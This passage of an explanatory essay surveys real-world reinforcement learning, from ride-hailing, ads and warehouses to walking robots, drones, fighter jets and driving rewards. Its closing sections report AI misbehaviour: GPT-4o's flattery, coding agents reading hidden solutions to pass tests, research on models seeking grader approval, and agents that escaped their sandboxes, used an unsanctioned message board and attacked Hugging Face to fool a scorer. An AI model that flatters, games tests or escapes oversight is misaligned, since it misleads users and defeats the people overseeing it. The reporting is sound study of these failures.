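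Finally, imported goods moved through storage about 20% faster in July and August 2025 than a year before, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that many things can change in a year. Alibaba retrained the policy during those months, as it aims to do every six weeks, and performance did not collapse. This is useful evidence because critics would expect retraining to cause trouble.

### What suitable uses have in common

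The economics survey uses these and other cases to identify the features of suitable uses, and notes that the opposite features are warning signs.

| Condition | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision affects later ones | A trip moves a driver across town | Every case stands alone |
| Decisions are frequent and results come quickly | DiDi matches every two seconds | Rare or one-off decisions |
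| Logs include the probability of each action | Meta added random changes of a known size | Logs list only the actions taken |
| The policy has a narrow job | One compression number per frame | The policy runs the whole system |
| A strong incumbent already does the job | DiDi's matching algorithm | The incumbent already gets all the available value |
| Mistakes are limited and reversible | An overstocked warehouse | One mistake could be catastrophic, with nothing to catch it |
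| A live comparison is possible | Switching methods every three hours | Only an offline score supports the policy |

Engineers can check the first condition before they build anything. Horizon, Facebook's platform for RL, includes a tool that looks for features of the present situation that help predict the next one. If it finds none, the problem has no sequence to learn from, so ordinary prediction will do and RL would add risk for no benefit.

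The probability of each past choice matters because a new policy usually has to learn from an older one's choices. On YouTube, a learned policy and other systems nominate videos, and a separate model ranks them all. The policy trains on recommendations that earlier systems made, so training has to correct for how often those systems picked each video. If the old systems would pick a video 1% of the time and the new policy would pick it 5% of the time, training counts that example five times. For rarely shown videos the multiplier could become very large, so YouTube caps it at about 20. When engineers raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52%, which is a large loss given that an improved version of the whole method gained 0.85%. The correction requires recorded or estimated probabilities, and YouTube had to estimate them because it hadn't recorded all of them.

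A strong existing system produces the logs, sets a standard that the new policy has to beat, and can take over when something goes wrong. In the cooling trials, the learned controller handed the plant back to the old one whenever it couldn't find a safe action. A company with no working system has none of these advantages and probably shouldn't start with RL.

### Small gains and large companies

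RL's gains in live use have varied too widely for "a few percent" to be a good summary. The survey describes typical gains over established systems as one or two percent, which roughly fits DiDi and YouTube. Meta's gains were much smaller, and some of the survey's other live cases did much better. At five hotels of a Chinese budget chain, a policy that chose the average room discount raised revenue per available room by 11.8%, measured against a weighted mixture of similar hotels. An Alibaba bidding system raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 13% across a thousand advertisers. The cooling trials saved 9% and 13% of the plants' energy. The hotel, bidding and cooling trials were smaller than the ones at DiDi and Meta, so their gains may not hold up at full scale.

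Engineers had spent years improving the systems that reinforcement learning had to beat, so small gains do not show that the method is immature. A gain of 0.17% over a well-tuned formula may be harder to achieve than a gain of 20% over a bad one.

Cost helps to explain why almost all the confirmed deployments of RL belong to a few very large companies, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and DiDi. Alibaba estimates that DeepStock saves it about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs. A retailer with a hundredth of the stock and the same proportional benefit would save about 133,000 RMB a year, which would hardly pay for one engineer. Alibaba's earlier RL system needed a dedicated team of scientists. A smaller company may therefore be right to avoid RL even where it would be safe.

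The hotel chain is the exception among the users, and it managed by keeping the policy's job very simple. The policy recommended a single average discount, and a conventional optimiser divided the rooms among direct customers, members and travel agencies. Managers could read the recommendations as a table.

### Maturity, or a careful choice of problems

The survey found no confirmed deployment in health care and only tests on historical data in finance. It attributes both findings to the conditions above: people in these fields can't experiment cheaply or safely on live decisions, often can't randomise them, and may wait a long time for results. The survey doesn't cover robotics, so the absence of robots from it is not evidence against deployment there.

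A sceptic could say that this shows the companies' good judgement but very little about RL, because they chose jobs where failure does little harm and almost any method is safe enough. There is also no count of failures. Companies have good reason to publish their successes and little reason to describe the projects they abandoned, so nobody can work out how often such attempts succeed.

The sceptic is right that these systems pass the damage test mainly because their owners gave them safe tasks. But choosing a safe task doesn't make a policy good at it. The policies at DiDi, Meta and YouTube passed the performance test because, on average, they beat the systems already in use in live comparisons. The evidence for this is strong at Meta and YouTube. Within these limits, RL is a mature tool for optimisation, at least for companies that can afford to build and measure it.

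The same evidence is a poor guide to uses where a single mistake can injure someone, because the live tests measured averages. Suppose Meta's new settings had made one campaign in ten thousand worthless and improved the rest by 0.18%. If the campaigns were of equal size, the average would still have risen by about 0.17%, and the test would have counted as a success. Meta could refund the advertiser whose campaign failed. A car that drove well on all but one trip in ten thousand would also have an excellent average, but no city should allow it on the road, because the bad trip could injure someone.

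## The case that it already works in the physical world

A heavy robot that takes a bad step can knock someone over, a danger that doesn't arise when RL is used to bid on advertising. Even so, several companies sell four-legged robots that walk with the help of RL. The most optimistic supporters of the method point to these robots and argue that simulation is now fast and varied enough for a policy to make its dangerous mistakes there and then work on real hardware at the first attempt.

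### Learning to walk in twenty minutes

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. The training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, compared with the 12 to 120 hours earlier teams had needed to train four-legged robots for difficult terrain.

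Training began with 4,096 simulated copies of the robot on one large map, all running the same policy. Each copy ran for 24 time steps, or about half a second of simulated time. The training program then pooled the 98,304 results, adjusted the policy and started again. After 1,500 rounds, the copies had taken about 147 million time steps in total, equivalent to 34 days of walking for a single robot.

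The terrain became harder as the robots improved. A copy might start on stairs 5 centimetres high, and the highest stairs were 20 centimetres. It moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its eight-metre square, and down a level if it covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required. Copies that finished the top level went back to a random one, so that the policy kept practising what it had already learned.

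No simulator matches a real floor exactly, so the team also varied the physics. Each copy had its own ground friction, with a coefficient anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25. Every ten seconds the simulator shoved the robot, changing its speed by up to a metre per second in each horizontal direction. The team added errors to the sensor readings too, in amounts based on measurements from the real machine. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average across all these conditions:

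maximise E[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one random draw of the physical conditions, R(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under them, and E is the average over all draws. A gait that works only at a friction of 0.8 will fail on most of the copies, so training favours one that works across the whole range. If the real floor's friction is within that range, the policy should handle it like any other variation from training.

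This can go wrong when real conditions are outside the range the engineers chose. Wet ice, for example, is far more slippery than anything in this range. The average in the formula can also hide falls under rare combinations of conditions.

Finally, the team froze the policy and ran it on a real ANYmal. They sent the policy's outputs straight to the joints as target positions, with no separate safety filter to check each action and replace unsafe ones. The robot walked up and down stairs. But it had to map the ground from laser scans, and errors in that map made it less reliable than its simulated copies, especially at speed. The team therefore capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second, whereas in simulation it had climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time at 0.75. Rudin and colleagues give success rates for the simulator but only sample runs for the real robot, so the experiment shows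 that the transfer can work, but not how often it fails.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) reports that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have since built deep RL into the control of their four-legged robots, for work that includes industrial inspection, deliveries and rescue. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view, because an inspection robot has to walk reliably to be of much use to customers.

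### Better simulators for drones and plasma

Random variation is not always enough. In drone racing, pilots wearing headsets steer by video from the drone's camera, and the drones fly at more than 100 kilometres an hour. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, found that a policy trained purely in simulation flew poorly on a real drone unless they corrected the simulator. They flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to model how far the drone misjudged its own position and how far its motion departed from the simulated physics. They then added both errors to the simulator and continued training there.

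The resulting system, Swift, raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It had some advantages, including a reaction time of about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. However, its camera refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs.

Swift's ten defeats are more useful to anyone considering flying such a policy near people. Four followed a collision with the other drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. It could not detect its opponent, and it flew for the fastest expected time even when it was comfortably ahead. That may be a sensible way to win races, but it led Swift to lose about one race in three after a collision. Its vision system also depended on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in the lighting could make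 it fail.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnets to hold very hot gas, or plasma, in place. Engineers normally build several controllers that work together, and each new plasma shape takes substantial further work. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced those controllers with one neural network on a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

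The team varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile during training. They also knew of some conditions in which their simulator was unreliable, so they stopped the run and penalised the policy whenever the simulated plasma entered one. The policy learned to avoid those conditions. This addresses the simulation gap, but only for simulator errors that engineers already know about.

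On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the policy after about 0.09 seconds. In the main test, the typical error in the plasma's current was 0.62 kiloamperes, compared with a target of 5 that the researchers considered reasonable. The typical error in its shape was 0.75 centimetres, compared with a target of 2. In another test, the policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, later applied RL to a different kind of plasma instability.

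The Lausanne results are strong evidence of accuracy, since the policy got no further training on the hardware. They provide little evidence of endurance, because the main test lasted about a second.

### Fighter jets with a pilot on board

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 test flights for the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school, said the team had changed the conversation "by showing this can be executed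 safely and responsibly". *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials would not tell reporters how often the AI had won. In May 2024 the aircraft carried the Secretary of the Air Force at more than 550 miles per hour, according to Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

RL's role is harder to establish. Kohler's official account refers to machine learning in general. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) is more specific. It describes flying a simulated X-62 with a neural network trained by RL and adding a safety filter to steer it away from other aircraft. RL probably trained at least some of the agents that flew the real jet, but this is an inference.

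The safety record is also too short to show that takeovers are rare. By the same calculation as for the Zurich delivery robot's ten clean runs, 21 flights without a takeover cannot rule out a takeover rate as high as 13% per flight. Even that limit assumes the same system flew every time, but the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights are better evidence that the Air Force can test new agents safely than that any one agent is safe.

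The tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the programme still lacked. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. By July, DARPA (2026) had announced flights by AI agents in F-16s from the ordinary fleet that were fitted with a conversion kit.

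A pilot still sits in the cockpit of those F-16s, with a switch that returns control to a human. In 2024, Valpiani warned that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). Two years later, as a DARPA programme manager, Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it. The Air Force can afford a trained pilot for every experimental jet, but a delivery company could not pay someone to follow every robot.

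### How far each skill has come

Tang and colleagues used their maturity scale, which runs from simulation to commercial products, to compare what different kinds of robot had learned to do with deep RL by 2024.

| Skill | Position in 2024 | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs | In commercial products | Stable machines, cheap hardware, good simulators |
| Walking on two legs | Walking, running and stairs, in fewer conditions | A small error can cause a fall, and hardware was costly |
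| Flying small drones | Mostly indoors without obstacles, apart from racing | A small error can cause a crash |
| Finding a route | Good results in tests, but rare in products | Few guarantees, and decisions that are hard to explain |
| Handling objects | Few deployments, with grasping ahead of the rest | Too many objects and tasks to simulate |
| Driving in cities | Simulation or tightly restricted tests | Very high demands on perception and control |
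| Interacting with people | Nothing above level 3, restricted real-world use | People are hard to simulate and costly to practise on |

Some of these entries are out of date. Robots that pool their experience can now pack phones, for example, and humanoid robots are now used in warehouses. The ratings were also approximate, because Tang and colleagues had to rely on what each team reported, and many teams described only one real-world trial.

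The ratings in the table are now more out of date than the reasons in its last column. Simulation training works best where engineers can list what might vary and give each item a plausible range. This is easy for friction, which is a single number, but no such number describes how a child behaves near a robot. A robot whose walking has been thoroughly tested can therefore still be unprepared for the people around it. Researchers have tried recording people's movements, learning models of those movements from data, and writing simple rules for how people walk. These methods have produced some robots that can move through crowds, but Tang and colleagues thought it unclear whether the methods would extend to harder tasks.

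### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots seem the obvious test of this, since their makers want them to work beside people. In May 2026 the American company Figure AI live-streamed its humanoids sorting more than 10,000 packages in a warehouse. They worked autonomously and occasionally paused for errors, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage.

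That is well beyond the walking demonstrations of 2024, but it is weak evidence about RL because the summary names Figure's control system, Helix-02, without describing how the company trained it. Tang and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2024, when Unitree and Boston Dynamics were demonstrating impressive two-legged robots without publishing technical reports that would show whether they had used RL.

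There have been a few reports of harm or near misses. In December 2025 a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked and hurt an engineer while copying human movements in a test in China, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). A month earlier, Figure's former principal robotic safety engineer, Robert Gruendel, sued the company. According to Futurism, he alleges in the suit that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. He also alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised his concerns.

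None of these reports shows that RL caused the problem. Older kinds of robot hurt people too. Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) reports that a technician is suing Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for that amount, claiming that a factory arm knocked him out while he was taking it apart. This case does not belong on a list of humanoid accidents. A fair comparison would need injuries per hour of work for each kind of machine, which a handful of news stories cannot provide.

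### What Waymo says about its cars

The optimistic view matters most in driving. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found only a few real-world examples of RL in full-size cars. In one, a policy learned to follow a lane by maximizing the distance driven before the safety driver intervened. In another, a cruise-control policy ran on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic, within limits that engineers set by hand.

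Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) links RL to two parts of the company's work.

Waymo uses *closed-loop* simulation, in which other traffic reacts to the simulated car. In a replay of a recorded drive, the other cars only repeat what they did that day, so if the simulated Waymo brakes early, the car behind may drive straight through it. Waymo says closed-loop simulation is essential for making use of techniques such as RL, which makes sense, because a policy can't learn the consequences of braking from traffic that doesn't react. A separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving both in simulation and on the road, so Waymo doesn't have to rely on the driving system to evaluate itself.

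Waymo says that techniques like RL are also part of a separate, AI-based safety system on board the car. This independent validation layer checks every path that the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo uses this design rather than relying on a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it is hard to tell why such a network does what it does. The design is unusual because the checker itself uses learning, whereas in most designs with a safety filter, engineers use conventional software to check a learned policy.

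Waymo has confirmed that RL is part of its safety layer and that its simulator makes RL possible. The company probably also uses RL to train some of the driving itself, since it would otherwise have little reason to mention RL when explaining its simulator. These statements don't show how much of the driving came from RL, or how well the cars would drive without it.

The mileage is therefore evidence about a complete system with cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps and the validation layer, so supporters of RL can't credit all of it to one training method. For the same reason, a Waymo crash would not by itself count against RL. Other developers may use RL quite differently, so Waymo's account is no guide to the whole industry.

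### Who was nearby, and who could stop it

The claim that RL is dependable enough for machines that move among people has three requirements: RL must control the machine, people must be within its reach, and it must work properly for a long time without someone ready to step in.

| System | Is RL in control? | People at risk | Who could intervene | Extent of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, 2021 | Yes | None reported | Research team | Sample runs |
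| Zurich delivery robot | Yes, for movement | Pedestrians | A person ready to press stop | 8.3 km in one district |
| Swift racing drone | Yes | Pilots flew remotely | Research team | 25 races of 225 metres |
| Lausanne tokamak | Yes, after the handover | Nobody in the vessel | Research team | About a second in the main test |
| X-62A | Probably, in part | Crews of both aircraft | Safety pilots | 21 flights, then 8 in April 2026 |
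| Figure humanoids | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Over 10,000 packages |
| Waymo cars | In part, share unknown | Passengers and the public | No human driver | Over 200 million miles |

No system in the table clearly meets all three conditions. The Zurich robot and the X-62A operated close to people, but each had a human who could take over at once. Waymo's cars have by far the longest record without a driver, but how much RL contributed to it is unknown. Commercial four-legged robots are the most likely exception, since some of them probably walk past workers every day with nobody watching. Tang and colleagues show that those products use RL, but they rate robots by where they run, not by hours worked or people hurt.

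The optimists are right that a policy trained in a simulator and then frozen can control a real machine precisely and sometimes beat the best humans. Many engineers would have doubted this ten years ago, and the critics who thought RL would never leave the laboratory were wrong. But these results don't yet show that RL is safe around bystanders, such as a child on the pavement.

A company can run supervised trials for years and still know little about how its robot behaves alone, because each cautious intervention prevents it from seeing what the robot would have done. When the Zurich team stopped their robot near children, for example, they protected the children but lost that information. Makers of four-legged robots may already have better evidence in their maintenance logs. They could publish the hours their robots have spent near people without a supervisor, along with every fall and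 collision in that time.

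## Whether a reward can describe safe behaviour

Records of falls and collisions can show how often a delivery robot hurts people. Before training the robot with RL, its designers also have to decide how bad a collision is compared with a late parcel, and express that judgment as a number in the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each step. A short route takes 2 steps but carries a 1% chance of hitting someone, which costs 100 points. A long route takes 5 steps and is completely safe. If the robot delivers the parcel either way, the average totals are:

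short route: 10 − 2 − (0.01 × 100) = 7

long route: 10 − 5 = 5

Training therefore favours the short route, and the robot will hit someone about once in every hundred deliveries. The algorithm has worked correctly. The designers set the penalty for one collision equal to the penalty for 100 steps, and the short route saves 300 steps for each collision it causes.

The long route scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 300 points, and even then the robot isn't safe everywhere. With a penalty of 400, the robot would learn to avoid this short route but take a similar one, worth 6 points, that has a 0.5% chance of a collision. Under any finite penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh some risk of collision. People also accept risk to save time, for example when they drive instead of taking a slower train, so this trade-off isn't necessarily wrong, but designers need to know how much risk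 their penalty allows.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how rewards in published research on driverless cars weigh crashes. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described the problem its algorithm had to solve, so they often wrote to the researchers for details. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate a score for a whole trip.

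The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it is halfway to its destination and then crashes. Any sensible reward should score the parked car higher, but seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. This can happen when a reward gives points for progress, because the points from the first half of the trip may outweigh the penalty for crashing.

Next they calculated how often a car could crash before the reward would rather leave it parked. At the break-even point,

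G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed. Take an invented reward that gives 10 points for a successful trip, −90 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The equation gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. This reward would rate a car that crashed every 100 kilometres as better than no car at all.

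Knox and colleagues compared the real results with crash rates for American drivers, including a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. Seven of the nine scored a crash higher than staying parked, so they set no limit on the crash rate.

The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, so the comparison is imprecise, but unreported bumps can't plausibly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads. The comparison also doesn't show that the trained cars crashed that often. All of these rewards could still be higher for a trip without a crash than for the same trip with one, and where careful driving sacrifices little reward, training will reduce crashes.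 The low penalty causes harm where taking a risk increases the reward, as it does on the robot's short route.

The results are better evidence of careless design than of a limit on what a reward can express. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits the algorithm and simulator the team used, and may have quite different effects with others.

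Low penalties are still in use. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 point for reaching their goal and takes off 0.75 for each collision. A car that hits one other vehicle and then arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for not moving. This reward may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would be a bad one for a real car.

### Why a bigger penalty can stop the car

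Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would easily make the long route the better choice for the delivery robot, but it could also keep the robot from learning to drive well. Training usually starts with a policy that can barely steer. Suppose the untrained robot hits something on one trip in five, even on the long route. That route is then worth 5 − (0.2 × 1,000) = −195 points, while waiting at the depot is worth 0, so waiting is the best choice at the robot's current level of skill. A robot that waits gets no practice, so it may never become good enough for driving to be worthwhile.

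Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this trap. Engineers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, so that the full penalty still applies by the end of training. Knox and colleagues did not test either method, and listed an experimental demonstration as future work.

Other researchers penalize the car for standing still. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on a formula that subtracts 0.1 points at every time step for this reason. The formula also adds the car's speed in metres per second at each step and subtracts 200 points for a collision. At the target speed of 8 metres per second, about 25 steps of driving would offset the collision penalty. The full reward subtracts another 200 points for coming too close to a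 collision, which should discourage crashes.

Designers could instead set the price openly in dollars. Knox and colleagues point out that US government agencies already put a value on reducing small risks of death, and that the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a passenger's time is worth 50 cents a minute (an invented figure), a car should accept at most a 1 in 23 million chance of killing someone to save one minute. Regulators and the public could debate a number like that more easily than a weight of 0.75, which means very little to anyone outside the team that chose it.

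### What a driving reward leaves out

Collisions are the easy part of writing a reward for driving, because everyone agrees that they are bad. Knox and colleagues also tried to write rewards for other things that passengers and the public care about. They considered rewarding progress by the share of the route the car had covered. Under that rule, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, though most passengers would much prefer the cancellations. Traffic law was no easier, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and prison, which have no common unit.

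*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that two vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, do not define safety in a way that a driving reward could use. The review also notes that a reward which penalises only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a careful drive. Some designers therefore add a penalty that grows as the time to a likely collision shrinks.

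Extra reward terms can also encourage unsafe behaviour. Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many more such terms, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A car could collect that bonus by staying parked, unless another term encouraged it to move.

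*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives a recent example of what a reward can miss. The researchers trained policies by letting simulated cars practise with one another on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies. The cars almost always turned from the correct lane and got through the test junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights. The researchers name reward design as one of the main problems to solve before such a policy drives in real traffic.

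A more detailed reward may not be enough. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a simple reward, which covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with a complex one that also covered comfort and lane position. After up to 100 billion training steps, cars trained with either reward rarely caused collisions among cars like themselves, but neither group coped with traffic that followed a different driving model. Both rewards penalised collisions, so the more likely problem is that the cars had trained with too narrow a range of drivers.

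### Learning the reward from people

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to any question, so the developers of language models, the most widely used products of RL, had to find another source of reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's judgements to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3.

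First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings. It gave each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores gave the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

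P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Finally, RL adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model was only a rough guide. It correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors whose rankings it had not seen in training. That is less bad than it sounds, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But a language model that pursues an imperfect score hard enough may find answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the version that had imitated people:

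reward = r − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The designers choose β. If RL makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty is about 2.3β, so the answer has to score well enough to outweigh that.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These results are strong evidence that people can teach a model a reward that they couldn't write down themselves.

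The reward in Ouyang and colleagues' study represented what their contractors liked under the instructions they had received. During training, the researchers prioritised helping the user, but in the final evaluation they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They left the conflict between these goals for later work.

### When users' approval became the reward

OpenAI had a well-publicised failure with people's ratings in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled anger. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

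OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so how much of the problem came from the ratings alone is unknown.

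The tests before release didn't stop it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. Like the new reward, the trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which can't show when people are approving of the wrong answers.

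OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day. The rollback could not undo any decision that somebody had already made on the model's advice.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Developers can avoid relying on people's approval if a computer can check the answer. A model might earn a reward when a sum is correct or when a program passes its tests, so flattery would not earn it a reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes this method as essential to training modern reasoning models.

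The checker can still reward the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that software tests examine only the finished program, so a model can pass them by fixing the bug, finding a copy of the official fix, or changing the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a set that researchers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved wrongly in a case that the task described. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, but RL would reward them just as it rewards deliberate cheating. Adding more tests doesn't easily solve this, because 61.9% of the extra tests that language models wrote rejected the correct solution.

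*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) measured how often finished products take such shortcuts. The researchers gave five coding agents 89 tasks and left a folder containing the solutions and tests where the agents could find it. Software recorded whether an agent opened the files, so the researchers didn't have to infer this from its answer. The table shows how often each agent opened them.

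| Model | No warning | General warning against exploits | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because the task instructions didn't forbid looking in the folder, though a note there described its contents. In one case Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. The middle column is more worrying, because a company can usually warn an agent against cheating in general but can't list every loophole in advance. Specific instructions worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the rule prohibited reading the files but perhaps not running them.

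Roth and colleagues tested finished agents, so their experiment doesn't show how much of this behaviour came from RL. It also missed any cheating that didn't involve the folder.

Cheating may also spread from one task to others. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, research has found that reward hacking learned in production coding environments leads to broader misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. *Countdown-Code* found a narrower effect in an arithmetic game where a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. A few examples of cheating in the material that models imitated before RL were enough to teach them to cheat, and the cheating carried over to other programming tasks.

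### Learning to please the grader

A program can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model could similarly learn to produce whatever its grader rewards, which looks the same in training as doing the task well.

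Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of an RL run, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and a user who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often the copies used that style:

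grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

If one copy uses the style 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the user would have a gap of about zero.

The gap tended to grow as RL went on. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty also depended more on what the documents had taught it about the grader. In one test, where finishing the task required breaking a promise, it was far more likely to keep the promise if its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

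This is the most direct evidence here that RL itself can make a model more sensitive to its grader. But Højmark and colleagues used a single training run without safety training, so their results don't show how strong the effect is in released products.

### RL's part in the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible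 to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

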